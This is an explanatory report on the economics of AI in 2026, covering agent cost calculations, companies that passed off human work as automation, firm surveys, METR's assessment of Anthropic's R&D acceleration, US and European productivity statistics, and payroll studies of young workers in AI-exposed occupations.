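A hypothetical insurance office pays its staff $45 an hour, so a request that takes 20 minutes by hand costs $15. For each request, its AI agent reads 30,000 tokens of new text, rereads 300,000 and writes 5,000, which costs 85 cents at the prices above. An employee spends four minutes reviewing each result and redoes the one in ten that is wrong. Connecting the agent to the office's records cost $72,000, which the office spreads over three years, and an engineer's maintenance work costs $8,000 a month.

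| Cost per request | 10,000 requests a month | 1,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Review | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Redoing failures | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Integration | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Maintenance | $0.80 | $8.00 |
| Total | $6.35 | $15.35 |

The large office saves more than half of its costs, while the small one loses money with the same agent. Halving the price of AI would save 43 cents per request, but halving review time would save $1.50. Similarly, the teams told Pan and colleagues that the cost of running models was negligible compared with the pay of the experts who would otherwise do the work. Many of those experts were doctors or senior engineers, however, and AI would make up a larger share of the total cost in work that pays less or needs less review.

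Maintenance is easy to underestimate because switching to a better model can make an agent worse. Developers adjust their instructions and tests to the behaviour of one model, and a new one may respond differently. For this reason, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep old models running alongside new ones. Most teams avoided training a model on their own data, partly because they would have to pay to repeat the training whenever the underlying model changed. Integration can also take longer than expected. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples to find out how well their agent worked.

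AI bills can rise even when the price per token doesn't change, because agents run for longer, users run more of them at once, and other agents check their work. Sumner's project cost $15,000 a day at public prices. Suppliers are also passing more of the cost on to heavy users. In *Getting more from each token*, GitHub told customers that from June 1, 2026 their use of Copilot would count against a balance of AI credits.

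GitHub has also tried to make the agent cheaper. *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports four experiments that saved between 2.3% and 5.5% each, for example by shortening the output that the agent reads. Even if the savings combined perfectly, the bill would fall by only about 13%, so a customer who starts running two agents instead of one would still pay much more than before.

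Rewriting Bun with AI added $165,000 to spending at public prices, though the better program may have been worth it. Three engineers working for a year would have cost several times as much. But Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave the program in Zig and keep fixing its faults one at a time, so the rewrite did not replace any engineers' pay.

### When people were doing the work

Some companies have said or implied that AI was doing a job when people were doing much of it. One alleged case is Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any website with one tap. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. According to the indictment, he told them that AI completed the purchases without human help except in rare cases, but the automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds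 of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, but hid how much human help it needed. In December 2023 Bloomberg reported that workers in places such as the Philippines were helping with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had made misleading statements, including that the system removed the need for people to take orders, although the vast majority of orders required human intervention at first. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

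Presto's system might still have saved a restaurant money, but mostly by moving the job to another country, where workers usually earn less. That saving wouldn't grow as AI improved unless the workers stepped in less often.

The facts about Amazon are less certain. Its Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so they can leave without going to a till. In April 2024 The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system, and that in 2022 they had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of 50. The report appeared as Amazon was removing the system from its large Fresh grocery shops in the United States.

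Amazon called this description inaccurate. It said that the staff mainly labelled shopping data to improve the system, and checked only the small minority of visits where the software wasn't sure what someone had bought. Amazon didn't publish a figure, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Labelling past visits is a normal part of developing AI, and the need for it should shrink, whereas correcting current receipts is supervision. An employee watching a video of a visit could be doing either. Even in the account Amazon disputes, the reported reviews took place after the customer had left, so the popular story that people in India watched shoppers live and rang up their purchases is exaggerated.

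Klarna, by contrast, had said openly that people still handled some of the conversations, so when it started hiring customer service staff again, it was only correcting a decision about how much to automate. Its original figures suggest why it needed to. If the assistant's 2.3 million conversations a month equalled the work of 700 people, each person would have dealt with one about every three minutes. Most of the conversations must therefore have been short and probably simple, such as questions about a payment date. Success with these was weak evidence that the assistant could also handle an angry customer with a disputed bill.

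## What companies report and what productivity statistics show

Klarna's assistant and the rewrite of Bun are single cases that companies chose to publicise. Surveys also reach firms with nothing to announce, and national statistics include firms that have never bought AI. Both show much smaller gains than the best cases. Surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and the most quoted results are often the easiest to misunderstand.

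### How many firms use AI, and how much

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The share for all firms was about 18% at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). Gowder notes that the Census Bureau changed its method late in 2025, so figures from before the change aren't comparable.

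Other surveys find far more users. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams in four countries asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers. The resulting paper, *Firm Data on AI* (2026) by Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and colleagues, found that 69% of businesses used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, gives a higher figure of 89% of organisations in *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*.

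Much of the gap probably comes from how each survey treats small firms. Suppose an economy has 90 small firms with five employees each and ten large ones with 500 each. If 20% of the small firms and 70% of the large ones use AI, then 25% of firms use it, but 66% of employees work for a firm that does. The Census Bureau gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank, so its figure resembles the 25%. Surveys that mostly reach larger companies produce figures closer to the 66%.

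Firms that use AI may use it very little. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The Productivity Institute reports that most workers use AI for no more than one or two hours a week, and that only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of it.

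The research company Gartner surveyed 1,303 people between January and April 2026 and found that 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of how they work (Gibson, 2026, *Businesses still battle to scale AI*). Economists at the US Federal Reserve similarly concluded that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

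### What executives say they have gained

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same share as before. In the same survey, 80% of individuals reported productivity gains, but only 6% of companies qualified as high performers (Blake, 2026, *Only 3% of Organizations Hit AI ROI Goals, Gartner Finds*). Gartner reported in October that just 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains (Kelly, 2026, *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'*).

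| Survey | Who answered, or whom it describes | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firm Data on AI*, winter 2025–26 | Senior executives in four countries | AI affected productivity or employment in the past three years | Under 20% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies | Any effect on operating profit | 37% |
| Gartner, October 2026 | Organisations | Reached the cost savings they wanted | 3% |
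| Gartner, October 2026 | Chief executives | Struggle to demonstrate financial returns | 44% |

These results are compatible, because a company that hoped to cut costs by 20% and managed 8% belongs in McKinsey's 37% but not in Gartner's 3%. Gartner's figure therefore depends on how much companies hoped to save as well as how much AI saved them. The headlines left out those hopes. Kelly's said that "just 3% of companies have recorded cost savings with AI", and TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) made the same omission.

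A question about costs also misses some of the benefits. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of US executives that the gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, not from cutting costs. A firm that used AI to launch a service two months early would have no cost savings from it to report to Gartner. But the executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure, so their answers need some discounting too.

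The Productivity Institute also reports that 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from AI. This is probably McKinsey's result rather than a second finding, because the report compiles other people's evidence and McKinsey has used the same 5% threshold to define its high performers. Bytes Technology Group, a technology company, commissioned the report, whose main advice is that firms redesign their work around AI.

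Executives have reasons to exaggerate what AI does for their companies, and many may not know what it does. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they explain productivity improvements to investors, even though its effect isn't clear in aggregate data. About 11% of the organisations in Gartner's earlier survey did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025, which makes it hard to say whether the spending paid off. Peck's *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) describes a dinner for personnel executives where one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill and no clear account of what it had bought.

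Poor record-keeping can't explain everything. According to the Productivity Institute, developers with AI tools write more than three times as much code, but their companies release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. Amdahl's law predicts this kind of result. Peck also heard that banks hold back projects because they fear liability if, for example, an agent buys something the customer didn't want.

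None of this has put companies off. Gartner found that 85% of them planned to spend more on AI in 2027.

### The claim that 95% of pilots return nothing

The most repeated statistic about AI in business is that 95% of pilot projects fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had disclosed, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences.

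For AI tools built for a particular task, the report gives three figures: 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had successfully put one to use. The 95% is everyone else. Most of those organisations never ran a pilot, so they can't have had one fail. Among those that did, the success rate was:

5% ÷ 20% = 25%

A success rate of one in four is disappointing but fairly ordinary for new business software. The rate for general chatbots such as ChatGPT is 80%, since 50% of organisations had tried them and 40% had put them to use.

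The definition of success was also both demanding and vague. Users or executives had to have noted a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that saved money without measuring it would count as a failure, as would one whose project needed a year to pay off. Yet the report says that 95% of organisations are getting "zero return", which is a much stronger claim than saying that nobody had noted a large return.

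If the percentages describe the 52 organisations whose staff gave interviews, the successful 5% is two or three organisations, and one more success would have lowered the headline failure rate by about two percentage points. Conference guests and people who agree to be interviewed are also not a random sample of businesses. The report attributes the failures to tools that can't learn or remember, and NANDA has an interest in that diagnosis because it develops infrastructure for AI agents that are supposed to do both.

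The report also found, though this got less attention, that employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. If the tools helped those employees, their companies' return was above zero, but nobody had recorded it. The report is reasonable evidence that many custom AI projects stalled in early 2025. This fits the Productivity Institute's more recent finding that only 46% of organisations had got beyond pilots.

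### What technical workers say

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. In one of three questions about value, METR asked them to imagine that their team had to replace them with copies of themselves who had no access to AI, and to say how many copies the team would need.

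The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected the value figures to be lower than the speed figures, because people use AI to make things they would otherwise have skipped. On one of the value questions, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

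METR gives several reasons to doubt these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. Developers in its first trial thought AI was saving them time when it actually slowed them down. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group, and may have corrected or overcorrected for the usual exaggeration.

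METR staff also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see what two of them had produced and is confident that both overstated the change. It suspected the same of two more. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, and METR thought even that person's gain was in quantity.

The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that respondents believed their own answers. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries and an employee whose work doubles in value doesn't usually get double the pay. It recommends asking managers instead, since they see what a whole team delivers. The survey's respondents do much more programming than most people, so even accurate answers would provide little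 evidence about gains elsewhere in the economy.

### A closer look inside one AI developer

The clearest reported gain for a whole organisation comes from Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment.

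METR measured output by how quickly Anthropic's models improved. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

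The interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR calculated the index using models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

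It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80%. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it had been. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the change, but thinks that other factors played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the removal and the kinds of evidence that were missing. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed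 the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and because of how the survey framed the questions.

The new assessment is stronger evidence than that survey because it measures results instead of impressions. But the results are scores on well-defined tasks, where AI is improving fastest. Anthropic also has almost ideal conditions for gaining from AI, because its employees build the tools, get new models first, and work mostly in code. A wholesaler or hospital that bought the same models is unlikely to see similar gains.

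### Output per hour in the United States and Europe

US productivity has grown quickly recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported on December 8, 2026, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter. Output grew while hours worked stayed the same. The annual rate is how much productivity would rise if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so productivity actually rose about 1.2% over the three months.

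| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% a year |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% a year |

The quarter was the best since 2020, but productivity grew by 2.4% over the whole year, which implies an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. The average since 2019 is more informative than a single quarter. If productivity had kept growing at its slower 2007 to 2019 pace, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. But the recent pace is close to the average since 1947, so the slow period before the pandemic may be the unusual one.

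Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, even though productivity grew overall. Workers have so far received little of the gain. Their hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, and their share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

Europe has access to much the same AI tools as the United States, but its productivity has grown far more slowly. The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, and by 6.7% in the United States. In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, cut its assumption for productivity growth in the coming years from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. These figures predate the agents of 2026, and the European Central Bank's cover whole economies, not only businesses. Much of the gap between the euro area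 and the United States opened before many firms had tried generative AI, so AI can't be its main cause.

### Is AI visible in the American figures?

Some economists think AI's productivity gains now show up in aggregate statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the study of customer-support workers, argued this in the Financial Times in February 2026. The government had just lowered its estimate of job growth in 2025 by about 400,000, while output still looked strong, so he concluded that productivity had risen by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Alex Imas changed his mind for a similar reason. He had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in experiments weren't yet showing up in aggregate statistics, but a large upward revision persuaded him in March that they were.

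The fastest-growing industries provide some evidence that AI is raising productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in this sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Computing and publishing firms are also among the heaviest users of AI, so an effect should appear there first.

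Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside technology. Peck reports that Slok's evidence is flat profit margins and revenue per worker in the S&P 500 index of large companies, excluding the seven biggest technology firms.

That is a useful check on executives' claims, but it doesn't rule out productivity gains. If every insurer processes claims more cheaply and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers benefit, and neither margins nor revenue per worker need rise. Spending on AI also lowers profits now, even if it pays off later. Slok also says that companies outside technology are pulling back from AI, which is hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding that 85% plan to spend more.

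Most of the research from the Federal Reserve falls between these positions. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity but has had a small effect so far. They note that the recent pickup in productivity seems mostly to predate generative AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national improvement, most of which came from a small set of industries. Productivity may also partly drive adoption, since productive firms tend to adopt new technology first.

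Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019 (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). At the average rate he calculated, output per hour rose by about 14% over that period. On that estimate, AI accounts for only a few percent of the growth.

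### What else raises output per hour

The most detailed argument against an AI boom comes from Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. *AI生产率叙事再遭质疑* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises his study. Luck attributes the faster productivity growth since 2022 to the end of labour hoarding. During the pandemic, companies kept more workers than they needed because they worried about finding replacements later. A factory that kept 100 workers when it needed 95 can raise output by about 5% without hiring, which also raises its output per hour by about 5% without any new technology.

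Luck tests this in three ways. First, he breaks down growth and finds that slower growth in labour accounts for the whole improvement, with a slightly negative contribution from technology. Second, he cites the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by 2.5%. Third, he compares industries and finds that those that had hoarded more labour later had faster productivity growth, while none of six measures of AI use had a statistically significant effect.

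The third test is the least convincing because it covers too few industries to detect a small effect reliably, and a result that isn't significant doesn't mean the effect is zero. Cakir Melek and Miller did find an association with AI. The adjusted measure from San Francisco is more persuasive, but it ends before the strong third quarter and relies on indirect estimates of how hard people are working.

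AI can also raise measured productivity before anyone uses it. Building a data centre adds to output but needs few workers relative to its cost, so output per hour rises even if nobody has become more efficient, as the investment firm GSFM notes in *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*. Construction and American-made equipment have this effect, but imported chips don't, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate national output. Furman likewise thinks AI still affects the economy mainly through demand, though its effect on what the economy can produce may be growing.

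Economists disagree about how much of the productivity growth comes from investment. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that credits much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour. Luck, however, finds that growth in capital has slowed. In *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (Marketplace, 2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says that investment in equipment and research has helped, and that people who changed jobs after the pandemic have now had time to get good at their new jobs.

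The answer matters for government budgets. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began including gains from AI in its federal revenue forecasts. According to Huxiu's summary, if annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower than expected, federal deficits over ten years will be about $300 billion larger.

### Why a small gain is hard to detect

The national effect of AI could be small even if the tools work well. For a rough calculation, suppose half of all workers use AI for an hour and a half each week, on work that would have taken two hours without it. Each of them saves half an hour out of a 40-hour week, or 1.25%. The average over all workers is about 0.6%, close to Furman's estimate. If the saving built up over three years, it would add about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, provided that people used the spare half hour for something useful.

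Revisions to the statistics are larger than that. BLS first estimated productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised it to 2.4% about a month later. It raised its estimate for the quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, almost entirely because new data showed higher output. Estimates can also fall. Brynjolfsson's calculation relied on a forecast that output had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate, published later that month, was 1.4%.

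Even perfect statistics would leave the ups and downs of the economy. In a recession, firms often keep idle staff and productivity suffers, and in a recovery it jumps. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its long-run trend by one percentage point in any given year, and that the years are independent. The number of years needed to be fairly sure that the trend has risen is roughly:

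years = (2 × typical difference ÷ increase in the trend)²

An increase of half a percentage point in productivity growth would take 16 years to detect, and an increase of 0.2 points would take 100. Detailed data on firms and industries can shorten this time because researchers can compare heavy and light users of AI in the same year, but they then have to show that the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

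Averages also hide differences between firms, which Furman divides into three groups. Most have barely begun to use AI. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet increased output. This is the low part of the productivity J-curve. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot. The second group's losses partly cancel the third group's gains, so national productivity can stay almost flat while some companies change a great deal.

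The formula also implies that a very large effect would show up quickly. If AI raised the trend by two percentage points, a year of good data would make the increase fairly clear. Furman expects growth of about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, which would take about four years to confirm. He says some people in Silicon Valley imagine 10% a year, but the figures up to the third quarter of 2026 show nothing like that.

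## What employment records show about replaced workers

Output per hour can rise whether a firm dismisses people or gives them more to do, so productivity statistics can't show how many workers AI has replaced. Payroll and tax records are more useful because they track people and jobs from month to month. An employer who needs less labour can lay people off, hire fewer, pay less or cut hours.

Only layoffs show up reliably in the national unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force who have no job and are looking for one. People whose pay or hours fall still count as employed. Weak hiring shows up only partly. A graduate who can't find any work counts as unemployed, but one who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university has left the labour force.

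US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year. In such a market, most people with jobs keep them, but people without jobs struggle to find work.

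### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known search for these missing hires uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, ranked occupations by exposure to AI and split them into five groups. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with those of the same age in the other three. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group.

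The latest revision, from August 2026, covers the period from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The gap is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and base pay changed little.

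A gap of 19% can arise even if far fewer than a fifth of these jobs have disappeared. Suppose two groups of occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but ten people work in the second group instead of the first. The groups then employ 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, yet nobody is out of work. Something like this may be happening, because total employment of people in their early twenties has changed only modestly in the ADP data. Somebody who trained as a programmer but works as a home health aide may still be much worse off.

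Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the comparison every month for 25,000 firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) gives the growth rates since then:

| Workers | Most exposed fifth of occupations | Least exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | Up 1.1% a year | Up 2.0% a year |
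| Aged 22 to 25 | Down 3.8% a year | Up 2.0% a year |

How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment weakened for young workers in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to AI, but not where they mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, add that employment fell among young people in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced people in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Language models are trained on textbooks too, so they may compete most directly with beginners. The economists describe these findings as a pattern, not as proof that AI caused the changes.

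### Danish workplaces with and without AI

ADP's records show people's occupations but not whether their employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used Danish data on both in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism and teaching, to answer a survey about AI chatbots. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. The national statistics office linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

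The study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change for AI users since November 2022 − change for similar non-users over the same period

The subtraction matters because AI users were already better paid. Those whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. The estimated effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

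Humlum and Vestergaard then compared the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with the rest. Total hours changed by the same amount in both groups, again to within 2%. Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI, but the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not lose more of these jobs than the others.

In the study, early-career workers' share of employment, which was about 8%, fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The data allow for a fall at most about 0.33 points larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Because only 43% of workplaces encouraged it, AI use could explain at most 0.14 points of the overall fall, or about a quarter.

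Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as detecting homework that pupils had written with AI. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, but too few did so to affect average pay.

These results describe the effect of chatbots, because the records end before companies had the capable agents of 2025 and 2026. Comparing firms also can't detect a change that every firm made. If all employers stopped hiring juniors because managers expected AI to do their work soon, comparing users and non-users of AI would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such "anticipatory hiring freezes" as a possible cause of the decline. They doubt that AI has had much effect on non-users, partly because 99.5% of the non-users they surveyed said that chatbots hadn't changed their earnings. But the survey went only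 to people who had jobs in these occupations, so it missed people who hadn't been hired.

The two studies agree more than their reputations suggest:

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Country and latest data | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users of AI in the same occupations |
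| Early-career jobs | 19% gap | A decline, but no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI |
| Pay | Little change in base pay | No average effect above 2% |

Studies differ on whether employers' use of AI explains the lost early-career jobs. An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, compares firms, as the Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard does, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. However, it identifies adopters from job advertisements that mention AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that these capture the use of ordinary chatbots. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also be changing their staff in other ways.

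### Other explanations for the missing young workers

Some economists, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), question whether AI explains the American pattern. A major reason is timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes evidence that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Interest rates were rising sharply then, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand.

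Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations by sensitivity to interest rates, young workers in AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves. The data on interest rates are less detailed and don't separate young workers from old, so the reply weakens the objection without disproving it. The gap also kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against the objection.

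The researchers conceded part of the argument about timing. When they accounted for changes in each firm's total employment, so that a general hiring freeze wouldn't count as an effect of AI, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They now attribute at least some of the earlier decline to other causes. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline, because few employers could have replaced many people with a chatbot in the first months after its release.

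The end of the pandemic hiring boom is another possible cause. Technology companies hired quickly in 2021 and then stopped, which hurt young programmers most. But by November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly the relative position they held before the pandemic, and they have since fallen below it. The gap also remains when the economists leave out technology firms and all computer occupations.

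That last result also counts against a tax explanation. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development over at least five years. A firm with $1 million in revenue that spent it all on programmers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite making no profit. This gave firms a reason to employ fewer programmers, but it hardly explains a decline in customer service jobs. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025, and the gap kept widening.

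Other objections are harder to answer. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data in 2026, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still pointed the same way, but were more sensitive to how they were calculated. Lambert and Schindler find that exposure to remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work.

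AI has probably contributed to the American gap since 2024, but these studies can't show how much. The Danish results don't contradict this, because they come from a different country and cover only the first year of that period.

### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers throughout the economy, the occupations it can do would shrink as a share of all employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, checks this using a monthly US household survey. A common way to measure such a change is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether they are rises or falls, and divide by two:

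change in the mix = ½ × the sum of all changes in occupations' shares

If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, the mix has changed by two percentage points.

The Budget Lab has found little relationship between exposure to AI and changes in total employment, according to the Stanford lab's summary. A follow-up study by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found no relationship after allowing for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations. This is good evidence against a rapid change across the whole economy, but the method can easily miss a change confined to young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample. Suppose 60% of them work in exposed occupations and a tenth of those move to other work. That would be serious for those workers, but it would change the national mix of occupations by only 0.4 percentage points.

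### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. The figure for October 2026 was only about 1,200 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

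Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has created 319,000 more jobs than the normal trend would have produced. The layoff figure is a count of announcements, while this one is an estimate relative to a trend, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The construction jobs are also temporary, and a graphic designer who loses a job can't easily become an electrician.

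The count of layoffs is too low in some respects because it leaves out companies that don't mention AI, companies that don't replace people who leave, and freelancers, who usually don't appear in payroll data either. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked what firms spent on online freelance marketplaces and on AI companies between 2021 and 2025. The firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of freelance work with about three cents of AI spending. This is unusually direct evidence of substitution, though spending records can't show whether the AI did all the work the freelancers had done, or how long employees took to check it.

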